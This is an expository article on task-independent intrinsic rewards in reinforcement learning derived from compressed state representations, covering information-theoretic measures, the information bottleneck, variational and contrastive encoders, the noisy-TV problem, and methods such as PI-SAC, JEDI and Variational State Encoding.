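# Task-independent intrinsic rewards from compressed state representations in reinforcement learning

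## What are intrinsic rewards and compressed representations?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Usually the reward is extrinsic, meaning that a person defines it for one task and supplies it from outside the agent. Examples are the score in a game and a robot's distance from a target. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience, without reference to a task. This reward may be high, for example, when an observation is unlike earlier ones or when the agent's predictions improve.

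Raw observations are poorly suited to such a computation. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, many of them irrelevant to anything the agent could predict or do, and two images of the same place rarely match exactly. Many methods therefore use an encoder, a neural network that maps each observation to a much smaller compressed representation, and compute the reward from that. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) find that much of the field uses two modules, one that compresses what the agent senses and derives a reward from the compression, and another that learns behaviour that maximises this reward. Information the encoder discards cannot affect the reward, so the choice of what to discard partly determines what the agent will seek out.

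### The reinforcement-learning loop

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. At each time step t the environment is in a state s_t, its full condition at that moment. The agent takes an action a_t, the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1} with probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), and the agent receives a reward r_t. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum

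r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A robot's camera shows the room it stands in and not the room behind the door. The formalism then adds observations: in state s the sensors deliver observation o with probability p(o | s), and the agent has to act on what its observations reveal.

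An untrained agent typically starts with roughly random actions and becomes more likely to repeat those followed by reward. This works when rewards are dense. But if the only reward comes after one particular sequence of ten actions, with four actions to choose from each time, there are 4^10 (1,048,576) possible sequences, and a random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it does, every policy it tries has a return of zero, so it has no basis for preferring one to another. Random actions also tend to undo each other (a step left cancels a step right), which keeps the agent near its starting point. The usual test case is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles to collect keys and open doors. Its rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network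 Distillation*).

One remedy is for a person to add intermediate rewards by hand. Aubret and colleagues object in their 2019 survey that this needs expert knowledge and often introduces errors. In a navigation task, a good local reward requires the shortest path to the goal, and whoever can compute that has already solved the task. The alternative is to add an intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one:

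r = r_ext + β r_int

The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. If r_ext is zero everywhere, or the designer leaves it out, the agent only explores. Burda and colleagues tested this case on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with an intrinsic reward that measures how unfamiliar an observation is. Their agent consistently found more than half of the game's rooms, and 21 rooms in one run. The score was not used as a reward, but it still rose for a while because reaching new rooms requires picking up keys, which earn points. The result is from 2018 and concerns one game, but it shows that a task-independent reward alone can get an agent well past the point where random actions stall.

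An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, whereas an intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already experienced. Novel places become familiar as the agent visits them, so generally no fixed policy stays optimal under an intrinsic reward.

### Three senses of "task-independent"

"Task-independent" can describe the reward formula, the encoder's training, or the usefulness of the experience the agent gathers. A method may be task-independent in one of these senses but not the others.

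A reward formula is task-independent if it contains no goal, score or target. This is easy to check by reading the formula, but a task can still enter through the set-up. If the agent's return stops at "game over", dying cuts off all future intrinsic reward, so the agent learns to avoid dying, which is a large part of doing well in most games. Burda and colleagues prefer to let the intrinsic return continue across games, partly because stopping it at "game over" may make the agent too cautious to explore.

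An encoder is task-independent if it was trained without any extrinsic reward. A representation learned from one task's reward depends on that task, whereas one learned separately can serve others. φ-EB, a method covered in the 2019 survey by Aubret and colleagues, rewards the agent for reaching rarely visited states, so its bonus is not defined by any task. But it measures rarity using features that the agent learned while estimating its return. Those features depend on whatever reward the agent was estimating, so the encoder is not task-independent if that reward is extrinsic.

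The remaining sense is that the experience serves many tasks, including ones nobody has yet specified. This is an empirical claim, so inspecting the formula or the encoder can't settle it. Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, give the basic argument for it, which is that environments change, so an agent benefits from knowing more about them than the current reward requires. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, explicitly assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

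### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Most of the rewards and encoders in this family are based on three quantities from information theory, which we can compute in a small example. An agent is in one of four equally likely rooms, with a television that shows one of eight pictures, chosen at random at every step. The agent's observation X shows both the room and the picture. The agent stays in the same room for the next step, when its observation is Y.

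Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With a base-2 logarithm, entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Four equally likely rooms have an entropy of 2 bits, and eight equally likely pictures have an entropy of 3 bits. Because the room and the picture are independent, their entropies add, so an observation has an entropy of 5 bits.

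Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Before the agent sees X, the next observation has 5 bits of entropy. After seeing X, the agent knows the next room but not the next picture, so 3 bits remain and I(X;Y) = 5 − 3 = 2 bits. Mutual information is symmetric and is zero when the variables are independent.

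The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

The KL divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits needed to record events that follow p with a code designed for q. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the agent at first gives each of four rooms a probability of 1/4, then looks and becomes certain of one. The divergence of its new belief from its old one is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. The divergence of the old belief from the new one is infinite, because the new belief gives three of the rooms a probability of zero. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution p(x,y) from the product p(x)p(y), which would be the joint distribution if X and Y were independent.

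### The information bottleneck

Compressing an observation X beyond a certain point discards some of its information, so some criterion has to determine what to keep. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, illustrate the problem with speech. A transcript takes up far fewer bits than the audio and loses nothing relevant if only the words matter, but it omits the information needed to identify the speaker. They propose choosing a second variable Y, the target variable, and defining the relevant information in X as the information X provides about Y.

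Let Z be the compressed representation. The encoder is a rule p(z | x), possibly a random one, for assigning representations to observations. The information bottleneck objective is to choose the encoder that minimises

−I(Z;Y) + β I(Z;X)

*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls I(Z;Y) the relevance of the representation and I(Z;X) its complexity. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each bit that Z retains about the observation. It is unrelated to the β that weighs intrinsic against extrinsic reward. Tishby and colleagues attach their coefficient to the relevance term instead, so their β is the reciprocal of this one, and raising it favors keeping more detail rather than less.

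The encoder sees only X, so Z cannot be more informative about Y than X itself is. This is the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), which, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains, is what creates a trade-off between compression and relevance. In the example it caps the relevance of any representation at 2 bits. Four encoders are worth comparing, and the lowest score wins:

| What Z keeps | I(Z;Y), bits | I(Z;X), bits | Score |
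|---|---|---|---|
| Room and picture | 2 | 5 | −2 + 5β |
| Room only | 2 | 2 | −2 + 2β |
| Picture only | 0 | 3 | 3β |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any β between 0 and 1, keeping only the room is best. At β = 0.5 it scores −1, compared with 0 for keeping nothing and 0.5 for keeping everything, where lower is better. At β = 0 there is no penalty for retained bits, so keeping everything, including the television, ties with keeping only the room. At β = 1 the penalty for keeping the room equals its value, and above 1 the best encoder maps every observation to the same point. Keeping everything is worse than keeping nothing once β exceeds 0.4.

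No encoder does better than one that keeps the room, which scores −2 + 2β. Z contains information about Y only through X, so I(Z;X) is at least as large as I(Z;Y), and the score is at least −(1 − β) I(Z;Y). Because β is below 1 and the relevance I(Z;Y) is at most 2 bits, the score cannot be lower than −2 + 2β.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the general form of the solution. In the notation used here, and with the divergence in natural-logarithm units, the best encoder satisfies

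p(z | x) ∝ p(z) exp(−D_KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | z)) / β)

The formula tends to assign an observation x to the representation z whose prediction about Y is closest to the prediction that x supports. The eight observations that share a room support identical predictions about the next step, so the divergence between those predictions is zero, and telling the observations apart does not improve the prediction. An agent cannot apply the formula directly, because p(y | z) is defined in terms of the encoder that the formula is meant to determine. The solution therefore has to be found by repeated approximation. The method also assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, while an agent with a camera has only samples.

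The best representation depends on the choice of target Y, even when the environment and the objective stay the same. Suppose Y is the current observation, so that Z must allow the agent to reconstruct what it sees now. Then I(Z;Y) equals I(Z;X), and the score becomes −(1 − β) I(Z;X). For any β below 1, the best representation now keeps all 5 bits, including the information about the television.

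### The noisy-TV problem

The television also shows how an intrinsic reward can go wrong. Suppose the agent's reward is the error of its forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The rationale is that errors are large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the agent learns. The agent soon learns that the room stays the same, but its best guess at the next picture will be right only one time in eight, however long it watches. In a corridor with no television, the error would fall to zero with practice. The agent therefore earns more reward by staying in front of the screen than by exploring places it could learn to predict.

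The noisy-TV problem is that a curious agent is drawn to input that is unpredictable but uninformative. Burda and colleagues present it as a thought experiment about agents rewarded for the errors of a forward model, and note that a coin flip would attract such an agent as well as a screen of white noise. They attribute the problem to confusing two causes of prediction error, lack of experience and randomness in the environment. Further exploration can reduce only the error caused by lack of experience. The problem also occurs in practice. When researchers placed a television in a simulated three-dimensional environment and gave the agent an action that changed the picture at random, the agent kept watching it, according to a 2019 survey by Aubret and colleagues.

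The reward in that experiment doesn't depend on any task, yet the experience it produces would prepare the agent for almost nothing. Compression might solve this problem. If the forward model has to predict just the room-only representation, the television no longer contributes to the prediction error. But this works only if the encoder discards the picture, and training an encoder to reconstruct the current observation would strongly favor keeping it.

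### Origins

Information-theoretic objectives were used to train representations before they were used in rewards. Linsker's 1987 paper *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* proposed that each layer should develop so that its output conveys as much information as possible about its input, subject to noise and to limits on the connections. He called this the principle of "maximum information preservation", or infomax. In his simple models, the layer keeps the features that vary most relative to the noise, such as the position of a patch of activity, and loses the rest. The learning uses no "desired" output or target variable and, as Linsker later put it, is driven by the statistics of the inputs. In the room-and-television example, a layer with eight possible outputs could therefore satisfy infomax by encoding the picture and ignoring the room, as long as its output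 conveyed the maximum of 3 bits.

Work on curiosity began at about the same time. By Schmidhuber's own account, his first systems, from 1990, rewarded an agent in proportion to the error of a neural network that predicted the agent's inputs. He later considered this optimistic, because it assumed that a predictor with a large error would improve. By 1991 he had concluded that noise would trap such an agent, and he proposed rewarding improvements in the predictor instead. A 1995 version measured the change as the KL divergence between the predictor's beliefs before and after an observation.

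In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber groups these under compression because any regularity that helps predict data also helps encode it in fewer bits. Curiosity then becomes a drive for compression progress, in which the agent is rewarded for saving more bits than before. Schmidhuber contrasts an agent that sits in the dark with one that faces a screen of white noise. The first agent's inputs are perfectly compressible and the second's are incompressible, but on his theory both should be bored because neither can make further progress.

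The bottleneck came from the theory of lossy coding. Claude Shannon's rate distortion theory finds the shortest code that keeps the average distortion of a signal below a set level, but someone has to choose the measure of distortion first. Tishby and colleagues regarded choosing that measure arbitrarily as choosing features arbitrarily. In their method, the relation between X and Y determines the measure, which is the KL divergence in the formula for the best encoder. The designer has to choose Y instead, which is at least an easier choice to state.

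Still and Precup (2012) applied this kind of reasoning to the agent's behaviour. Their agent maximises the information that the current state and action carry about the next state, plus the expected return, minus the information that its actions carry about the state, which measures the policy's complexity in bits. The first term is related to empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. The resulting policy favours actions whose likely outcomes differ most, in KL divergence, from what happens on average. This preference remains even when the policy becomes fully deterministic, so exploration no longer depends on random behaviour.

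Still and Precup test the objective on a world with two states and no extrinsic reward. In one state the agent can reliably stay or leave, and in the other the next state is a coin toss whatever the agent does. An agent that maximized only predictability would never leave the reliable state and would learn nothing about the other. Under Still and Precup's objective, the agent stays in the reliable state with probability 3/4 at each step there. It then spends two-thirds of its time in that state, and each state and action carry about 0.58 bits of information about the next state, compared with zero for an agent that never leaves. The agent also doesn't get stuck in the coin-toss state, because an outcome that nothing predicts adds no predictive information.

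The theory assumes that the agent observes the state directly, and its worked examples are tiny. It compresses the policy by treating an action as a summary of the state, but it does not address how an agent should compress a camera image.

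## How does a neural network learn a compressed representation?

The information bottleneck objective defines a good representation, but evaluating it requires probabilities that an agent with a camera does not know. Training methods therefore optimise a quantity that a network can compute from samples, usually a bound on mutual information. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies these methods by what the encoder receives, what it must predict, how the loss scores the prediction, and what constraint, if any, applies to the representation.

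### Why mutual information is hard to compute

The information that a representation Z retains about an observation X is

I(Z;X) = E[log p(z | x) / p(z)]

where E is an average over observations and their representations. The encoder supplies p(z | x). The denominator is the overall distribution of representations, p(z) = ∫ p(x) p(z | x) dx, which is an average over every observation the agent could receive. In the room-and-television example this average has 32 terms. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels consists of 21,168 numbers with 256 possible values each, and nobody knows how probable each image is. The relevance term I(Z;Y) also needs p(y | z), which depends on the same unknown distribution.

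Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, mention that the calculation is feasible when all the variables are discrete or all are jointly Gaussian. Neither case helps with camera images, which are too numerous to tabulate and are not Gaussian. The usual alternative is a variational bound, which replaces the unknown distribution with an approximation that a network can compute. Because a KL divergence is never negative, we know whether the result is an upper or a lower bound on the true value. Below, p stands for true distributions, while q, r and b stand for approximations. Most of these methods use natural logarithms, which give information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

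### A small layer, added noise or a penalty

The simplest way to compress is to give the encoder few outputs, such as 50 numbers for a whole image. This limits the size of the representation but not the information in it, since a single real number can in principle carry any number of bits. A small layer strictly limits the information only if its outputs are discrete. One such design, which Li and colleagues list among the constraints, replaces the encoder's output with the nearest of K stored vectors, so the representation can carry at most log₂ K bits.

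Another option is to add noise. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, then draws the feature from that Gaussian distribution. If two observations have overlapping distributions, nothing that uses the features can reliably distinguish them. But training can cancel the noise by moving the means apart or shrinking the standard deviations. When Alemi and colleagues removed the penalty on retained information, the standard deviations shrank towards zero and the network became almost deterministic.

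An explicit penalty in the loss makes each retained bit costly, so the encoder gains nothing by cancelling the noise unless the extra information improves its predictions. Most of the methods that deserve the name "bottleneck" combine noise with a penalty. (Drop-Bottleneck, which a later section covers, drops whole features at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.)

### The variational autoencoder

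A variational autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input. The encoder turns an observation x into a noisy representation z, and a second network, the decoder, uses z to assign a probability q(x | z) to the original observation. The target variable is thus the observation itself. The loss is

L = E[−log q(x | z)] + E[D_KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))]

where r(z) is a reference distribution, typically a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every feature. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. If the decoder predicts each pixel with Gaussian noise of fixed size, this term is the squared error up to scaling and a constant. The second term is small when the representation of every observation looks like a draw from the same reference distribution.

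Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, call the first term the distortion D and the second the rate R, and show that

H(X) − D ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ R

The rate R is the average number of extra nats needed to record a representation with a code designed for r(z). Training reduces D, which raises a lower bound on the retained information, and reduces R, which lowers an upper bound. Multiplying R by a coefficient β gives the β-VAE, in which a larger β favours shorter codes over better reconstructions.

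The standard loss has β = 1, and at that value it may not depend on how much information the representation retains. The bottleneck score for reconstructing the current observation is −(1 − β) I(Z;X), which is zero for every encoder when β = 1. A sufficiently powerful decoder can model the images without using z and achieve the same loss as one that relies on z completely.

Alemi and colleagues demonstrated this on synthetic data in which each observation carried 0.5 nats about a hidden two-valued variable. A variational autoencoder reproduced the data distribution, yet its representation had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model with a target rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the hidden variable almost perfectly. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, 14 of their models had losses below 91.2 nats, but the rates of those models ranged from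 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of a useful representation. An intrinsic reward computed from the 0.0002-nat code would barely change with what the agent saw.

### The variational information bottleneck

The rate is an upper bound whatever the target variable, and the proof takes two lines. For any reference distribution r(z),

log p(z | x) / r(z) = log p(z | x) / p(z) + log p(z) / r(z)

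Averaging both sides over observations and representations gives

E[D_KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))] = I(Z;X) + D_KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

The last term cannot be negative, so I(Z;X) is at most the rate. The two differ by D_KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)), which is zero only when the reference distribution r(z) equals the true overall distribution of representations p(z).

The room-only encoder in the room-and-television example uses four equally likely codes, and I(Z;X) is 2 bits. If r gives each of these codes a probability of 1/4, the rate is 2 bits and the bound is exact. If r spreads its probability evenly over eight codes, four of which the encoder never uses, the rate is 3 bits. The encoder still retains 2 bits of information, and the extra bit comes from the mismatch between r and the codes in use. With a fixed r, an encoder can therefore lower its penalty either by retaining less information or by rearranging its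 representations so that their distribution is closer to r.

The other half of the objective needs a lower bound on relevance. A decoder q(y | z) predicts the target from the representation, and by the same reasoning about KL divergences

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y | z)]

H(Y) does not depend on the encoder, so training can ignore it. Combining the two bounds gives the loss that Alemi and colleagues minimise:

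L = E[−log q(y | z)] + β E[D_KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))]

If Y is the observation itself, this is the β-VAE loss. With a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian reference, the penalty has a closed form. A feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. This is zero for μ = 0 and σ = 1, when the feature carries no information, and about 3.8 nats for μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. The encoder samples each feature by computing z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Because ε doesn't depend on the network's weights, ordinary gradient descent can adjust μ and σ despite the random sampling.

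Alemi and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with the digit's label as the target. The error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the baseline network without the bottleneck. They got their best results with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was roughly 10 to 100 bits. When β was above about 0.01, the error rose steeply because the representation carried less than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The gain is modest, and they do not claim state-of-the-art accuracy, but the experiment shows that the penalty controls the amount of information in a network trained on images.

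A loss of the same form can train an encoder to predict the next observation or a task-specific target such as the agent's return. Pei and Hou (2019), in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use the return as the target Y, so their representation is not task-independent. It keeps what predicts extrinsic reward, and they report that this lets agents learn from fewer samples.

### Contrastive learning

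Predicting a whole image with a decoder is expensive. Contrastive learning replaces the prediction with a multiple-choice question: given x, which of K candidates y₁, …, y_K is its true partner? The true partner y₁ might be the next observation, and the other candidates usually come from other pairs in the same training batch. The encoder produces representations of x and of each candidate, and a score f(x, y), often the dot product of the two representations, measures how well they match. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

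L = −E[log (exp f(x, y₁) / Σ_k exp f(x, y_k))]

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The loss bounds the mutual information from below:

I(X;Y) ≥ log K − L

*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) derives this from the decoder bound I(X;Y) ≥ E[log q(y | x) / p(y)], which holds for any q. It sets q(y | x) to p(y) multiplied by K times the fraction in the loss. The unknown p(y) then cancels, leaving log K plus the logarithm of the fraction, and an averaging inequality completes the proof. This cancellation makes the method practical because no network has to assign a probability to an image. If the score depends on x only through the representation Z, the same number is a lower bound on I(Z;Y).

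The batch size limits the estimate. The fraction never exceeds 1, so the loss L is never negative, and the estimate log K − L is at most log K, whatever the scoring function. In the room-and-television example, successive observations share 2 bits of information. With two candidates, the estimate cannot exceed 1 bit, and it reaches only 0.75 bits because the false candidate shows the same room as the true one a quarter of the time. With 256 candidates, it reaches about 1.99 bits. But if the true value were 20 bits, the estimate with 256 candidates could not exceed 8 bits, and raising that limit to 20 bits would require a batch of about a million.

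When the information exceeds log K, a powerful network will probably reach the cap after a few rounds of training, according to *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The loss is then close to zero, which leaves the encoder very little signal to learn from. The cap is harmless where the quantity of interest is small. For example, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) applies InfoNCE to physics problems where the information is at most a few bits.

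Estimators without the cap have a different weakness. MINE, for example, trains a network T to maximise

E_p(x,z)[T] − log E_p(x)p(z)[exp T]

where the first average is over true pairs and the second over mismatched ones. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the true information. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, likewise find that the existing lower bounds have either high bias or high variance when the information is large. This makes some published measurements hard to interpret. Pei and Hou used MINE to track I(Z;X) while an agent learned the Atari game *Pong*, and saw it rise and then fall, which they interpret as memorising followed by compression. The shape of the curve is suggestive, but the estimates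 are weak evidence of how many bits the network held.

### Compressed predictive information

Lee, Fischer and colleagues, in *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (2020), combine a contrastive loss with an explicit penalty. Their target is the predictive information, which is the mutual information between past and future. The input X consists of three past camera frames and the next three actions, and the target Y consists of the next three frames and rewards. They minimise

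β I(Z;X | Y) − I(Z;Y)

The first term is the residual information, which is what Z retains about X that the future does not share. Z depends only on X, so the residual equals I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). Substituting this into the objective gives the ordinary information bottleneck with a coefficient of β/(1 + β). In the room-and-television example, an encoder that keeps only the room has no residual information, and one that also keeps the picture has 3 bits.

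A second encoder, b(z | y), predicts the representation from the future and makes both terms computable. The loss for one example in a batch of K is

β log [p(z | x) / b(z | y)] − log [b(z | y) / ((1/K) Σ_k b(z | y_k))]

On average, the first logarithm is an upper bound on the residual information. The second is the InfoNCE bound with b as the score. The batch size is 256, so the estimate of relevance cannot exceed 8 bits.

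The full algorithm, PI-SAC, adds this loss to soft actor-critic, a standard method for learning continuous movements from extrinsic reward. The compression loss and soft actor-critic share an image encoder, so the loss shapes the features the agent uses to act. As published, PI-SAC depends on the task, because the loss's target includes rewards and learning to estimate the agent's return also trains the encoder.

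Lee and colleagues compared compressed and uncompressed agents on three tasks from DM Control, a suite of simulated bodies that an agent has to move or balance. They set β to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, with five runs each. Some compression made learning faster and more stable, but too much harmed it. On Cheetah Run, where a two-legged body has to run, the residual information at the end of training was about 947 nats without the penalty (β = 0), about 6 nats at β = 0.01, and close to zero at β = 1. The agent with β = 0.01 performed best. Every setting used the same 50 features with the same fixed noise, so the noise alone did not compress the representation.

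The paper plots these agents' returns as curves and gives a table only for its comparison with other algorithms. After 100,000 steps of Cheetah Run, PI-SAC scored 460 ± 93, and the three other algorithms scored between 299 and 344. On Walker Walk it scored 514 ± 89, below the 612 ± 164 of an algorithm called DrQ. These differences do not isolate the effect of compression, because the algorithms also differ in network size and other details. The comparison across values of β is better evidence, though it covers only three tasks with five runs each.

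Discarding information might speed up learning by reducing the amount of data needed. *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* cites a bound on the difference between the relevance measured on N training examples and the true relevance. The bound grows in proportion to 2^I / √N, where I is the number of bits the representation retains about the training inputs, so each additional bit requires four times as much data for the same guarantee. The paper offers this as a possible explanation and does not test it directly.

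One of their failures illustrates the InfoNCE cap. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target whose position changes only between episodes. The encoder learned the target's position and ignored the arm, because the target alone was enough to pick out the right clip from the batch. Randomly shifting the images by up to four pixels solved the problem. *Deep RL at Scale* (2023) later used the same compression objective for a fleet of real robots that sorted waste in office buildings.

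### Inverse models

An inverse model infers the action from the observations before and after it. The encoder maps both observations to representations z_t and z_{t+1}, and a classifier predicts the action a_t. The loss is

L = −E[log q(a_t | z_t, z_{t+1})]

The target variable is the action, so the decoder bound again implies that the two representations carry at least H(A) − L of information about it. With four equally likely actions, H(A) is 2 bits, so minimising the loss requires at most 2 bits from a pair of images. But the loss does not penalise the encoder for retaining more. Any compression comes from the size of the layer or from the lack of a training signal for other features.

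The bound also depends on how the agent behaves. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the classifier can predict the action from z_t alone, without learning anything about the action's effect. Choosing actions at random prevents this. Lee and colleagues also caution that an inverse model reflects only what the agent can immediately affect, which may not be enough for a task.

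### Predicting the next representation

A network can also predict the next representation instead of the next image. A predictor g takes the current representation and action, and the loss is the squared error

L = E[‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²]

This avoids both the decoder and the false candidates of contrastive learning, but the encoder now produces its own target. If it maps every observation to the same point, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, a failure called representation collapse. The earlier losses do not favor collapse in the same way, because a constant representation makes actions harder to predict and gives an InfoNCE loss of log K, which corresponds to an estimate of zero information.

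Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, interpret this kind of training, which they call joint-embedding prediction, as an information bottleneck. They write the loss as a KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for the next representation and the predictor's. With Gaussian noise of fixed size, this reduces to the squared error. Let X′ and Z′ be the next observation and its representation, and leave out the action for simplicity. The definitions then give

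L = I(Z′;X′) − I(Z;Z′) + E[D_KL(p(z′ | z) ‖ q(z′ | z))]

The last term is the predictor's error, which is zero when the predictor is perfect. The remaining terms equal the information the next representation retains about its observation, minus the part that the current representation can predict. In the room-and-television example, with a perfect predictor, the loss equals the bottleneck score at β = 1. It is 3 bits for an encoder that keeps the picture, with or without the room, and zero for one that keeps only the room or nothing. Self-prediction therefore penalises keeping the unpredictable picture but does not favour a useful representation over a collapsed one.

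Redundancy reduction adds two penalties to break the tie. The first penalizes features that vary too little across a batch, which rules out a constant representation. The second penalizes correlations between features, which stops the encoder from copying one feature into all the rest. In the example, if two binary features both vary, are uncorrelated and are perfectly predictable, together they must identify the room. VICReg is a well-known method of this kind. Its penalties act on variances and correlations, which determine the information in a representation only under further assumptions, such as Gaussian features.

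JEDI, a model that learns to predict Atari games, relies on its training procedure to keep the encoder from collapsing to a constant representation. It blocks gradients through the target, so the encoder cannot reduce the error by moving the next representation towards the prediction, and it trains the encoder at 0.3 times the predictor's learning rate. A constant representation would still have zero prediction loss, but training is less likely to reach one. JEDI also predicts rewards and the end of the game from the representation, which also discourages collapse but makes the encoder depend on the task.

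Lim and colleagues acknowledge that JEDI only partly fits the bottleneck interpretation. Their decomposition also includes a compression term for the current observation and a regulariser that training would have to optimise explicitly to recover the full bottleneck objective, which JEDI does not do. In tests on five Atari games, JEDI outperformed a version that predicted the next representation directly with squared error, and a version that used a separately trained autoencoder did worst. All of these agents learned from the game's score, so the ranking may not hold for an agent that has only intrinsic rewards.

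## Can the number of bits an observation costs serve as a reward?

An efficient code gives frequent events short descriptions and rare events long ones. The ideal length for an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits. A room that the agent sees half the time takes 1 bit, and a room it sees one-sixteenth of the time takes 4 bits. An agent rewarded by this code length gets more reward for going where it has seldom been.

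Suppose an agent divides its time among five rooms in shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Its average reward is 1.875 bits per step, which is the entropy of its visits. Visiting all five rooms equally often would raise the average to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, the maximum for five rooms. Rewarding code length therefore favours even coverage. The reward also never runs out, since an agent that knows all five rooms thoroughly still earns 2.32 bits per step by visiting them equally often.

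If the eight-picture television is in the busiest room, each observation there takes 1 + 3 = 4 bits to encode, as many as a room that the agent sees one-sixteenth of the time. A reward based on the code length of raw observations therefore has the noisy-TV problem, which is one reason to compute the code length from a compressed representation instead.

### The cost of a representation

If an encoder is deterministic and has discrete outputs, an observation x with code z costs −log₂ p(z) bits. This equals D_KL(p(z | x) ‖ p(z)), because p(z | x) puts all its probability on one code. The divergence is also defined for a noisy encoder. With the reference distribution r(z) in place of the unknown p(z), the reward is the rate of a single observation:

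r_int(x) = D_KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))

For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian reference, dividing the earlier closed form by ln 2 gives the number of bits a feature takes. If the encoder's variance is 0.25, a feature with a mean of 0.5 takes about 0.64 bits, and one with a mean of 2 takes about 3.34 bits. A feature with a mean of 0 still takes 0.46 bits, because the encoder's distribution is narrower than the reference. The total for an image is the sum over its separate features, and computing it takes only one pass through the encoder.

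Training links the reward for x to how often the agent has seen x, since the reward formula has no term for frequency. The loss averages the penalty over the training data, so a bit used to encode a common observation adds more to the loss than a bit used to encode a rare one. The encoder can reduce its loss by placing common observations close to the reference, but whether trained networks do this has to be tested empirically.

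### Variational State Encoding

The most direct version uses the KL term of a variational autoencoder. Klissarov, Islam and colleagues (*Variational State Encoding as Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) train the autoencoder on what the agent observes and add its KL term, weighted by β, to the extrinsic reward. At regular intervals, their algorithm updates the policy, trains the autoencoder on the latest batch of observations and discards the batch.

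They present the reward as an approximation to Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. The resemblance is loose. In Bayesian surprise, the belief after one observation is the starting point for the next, so repeated observations soon stop being surprising. The autoencoder's reference distribution never changes, so an observation that needs a precise code can keep earning a high reward no matter how often the agent sees it.

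Klissarov and colleagues tested the method on three tasks from MiniGrid, a set of grid mazes in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and gets a reward only at the goal. The agent did much better than one without an intrinsic reward. In two of the three mazes, it also beat an agent with the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards the error of a forward model. As the researchers made the environment more random, the ICM agent's performance fell, while the autoencoder agent's held up. This makes sense, because the autoencoder does not predict what happens next. A television would still distract the agent, however, because the autoencoder has to reproduce the picture on the screen.

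The KL term was highest in hallways, in sight of the door and near the goal. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the surprising places in these mazes may also be the useful ones. If so, the KL reward could raise the score without measuring novelty. They also tested it on three simulated bodies that receive dense extrinsic rewards for moving. It doubled the final score of a running two-legged body, improved a hopping one and made a walking one worse. All of these experiments included extrinsic reward, so they do not show how an agent behaves with the KL reward alone.

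### Curiosity-Bottleneck

*Curiosity-Bottleneck* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2019) begins with the example of a robot on a crowded street, which should not treat a familiar place as new just because the faces there are unfamiliar. An autoencoder would have to encode the faces. Kim and colleagues instead train the encoder to predict the agent's extrinsic return, so that it can discard whatever is irrelevant to the task.

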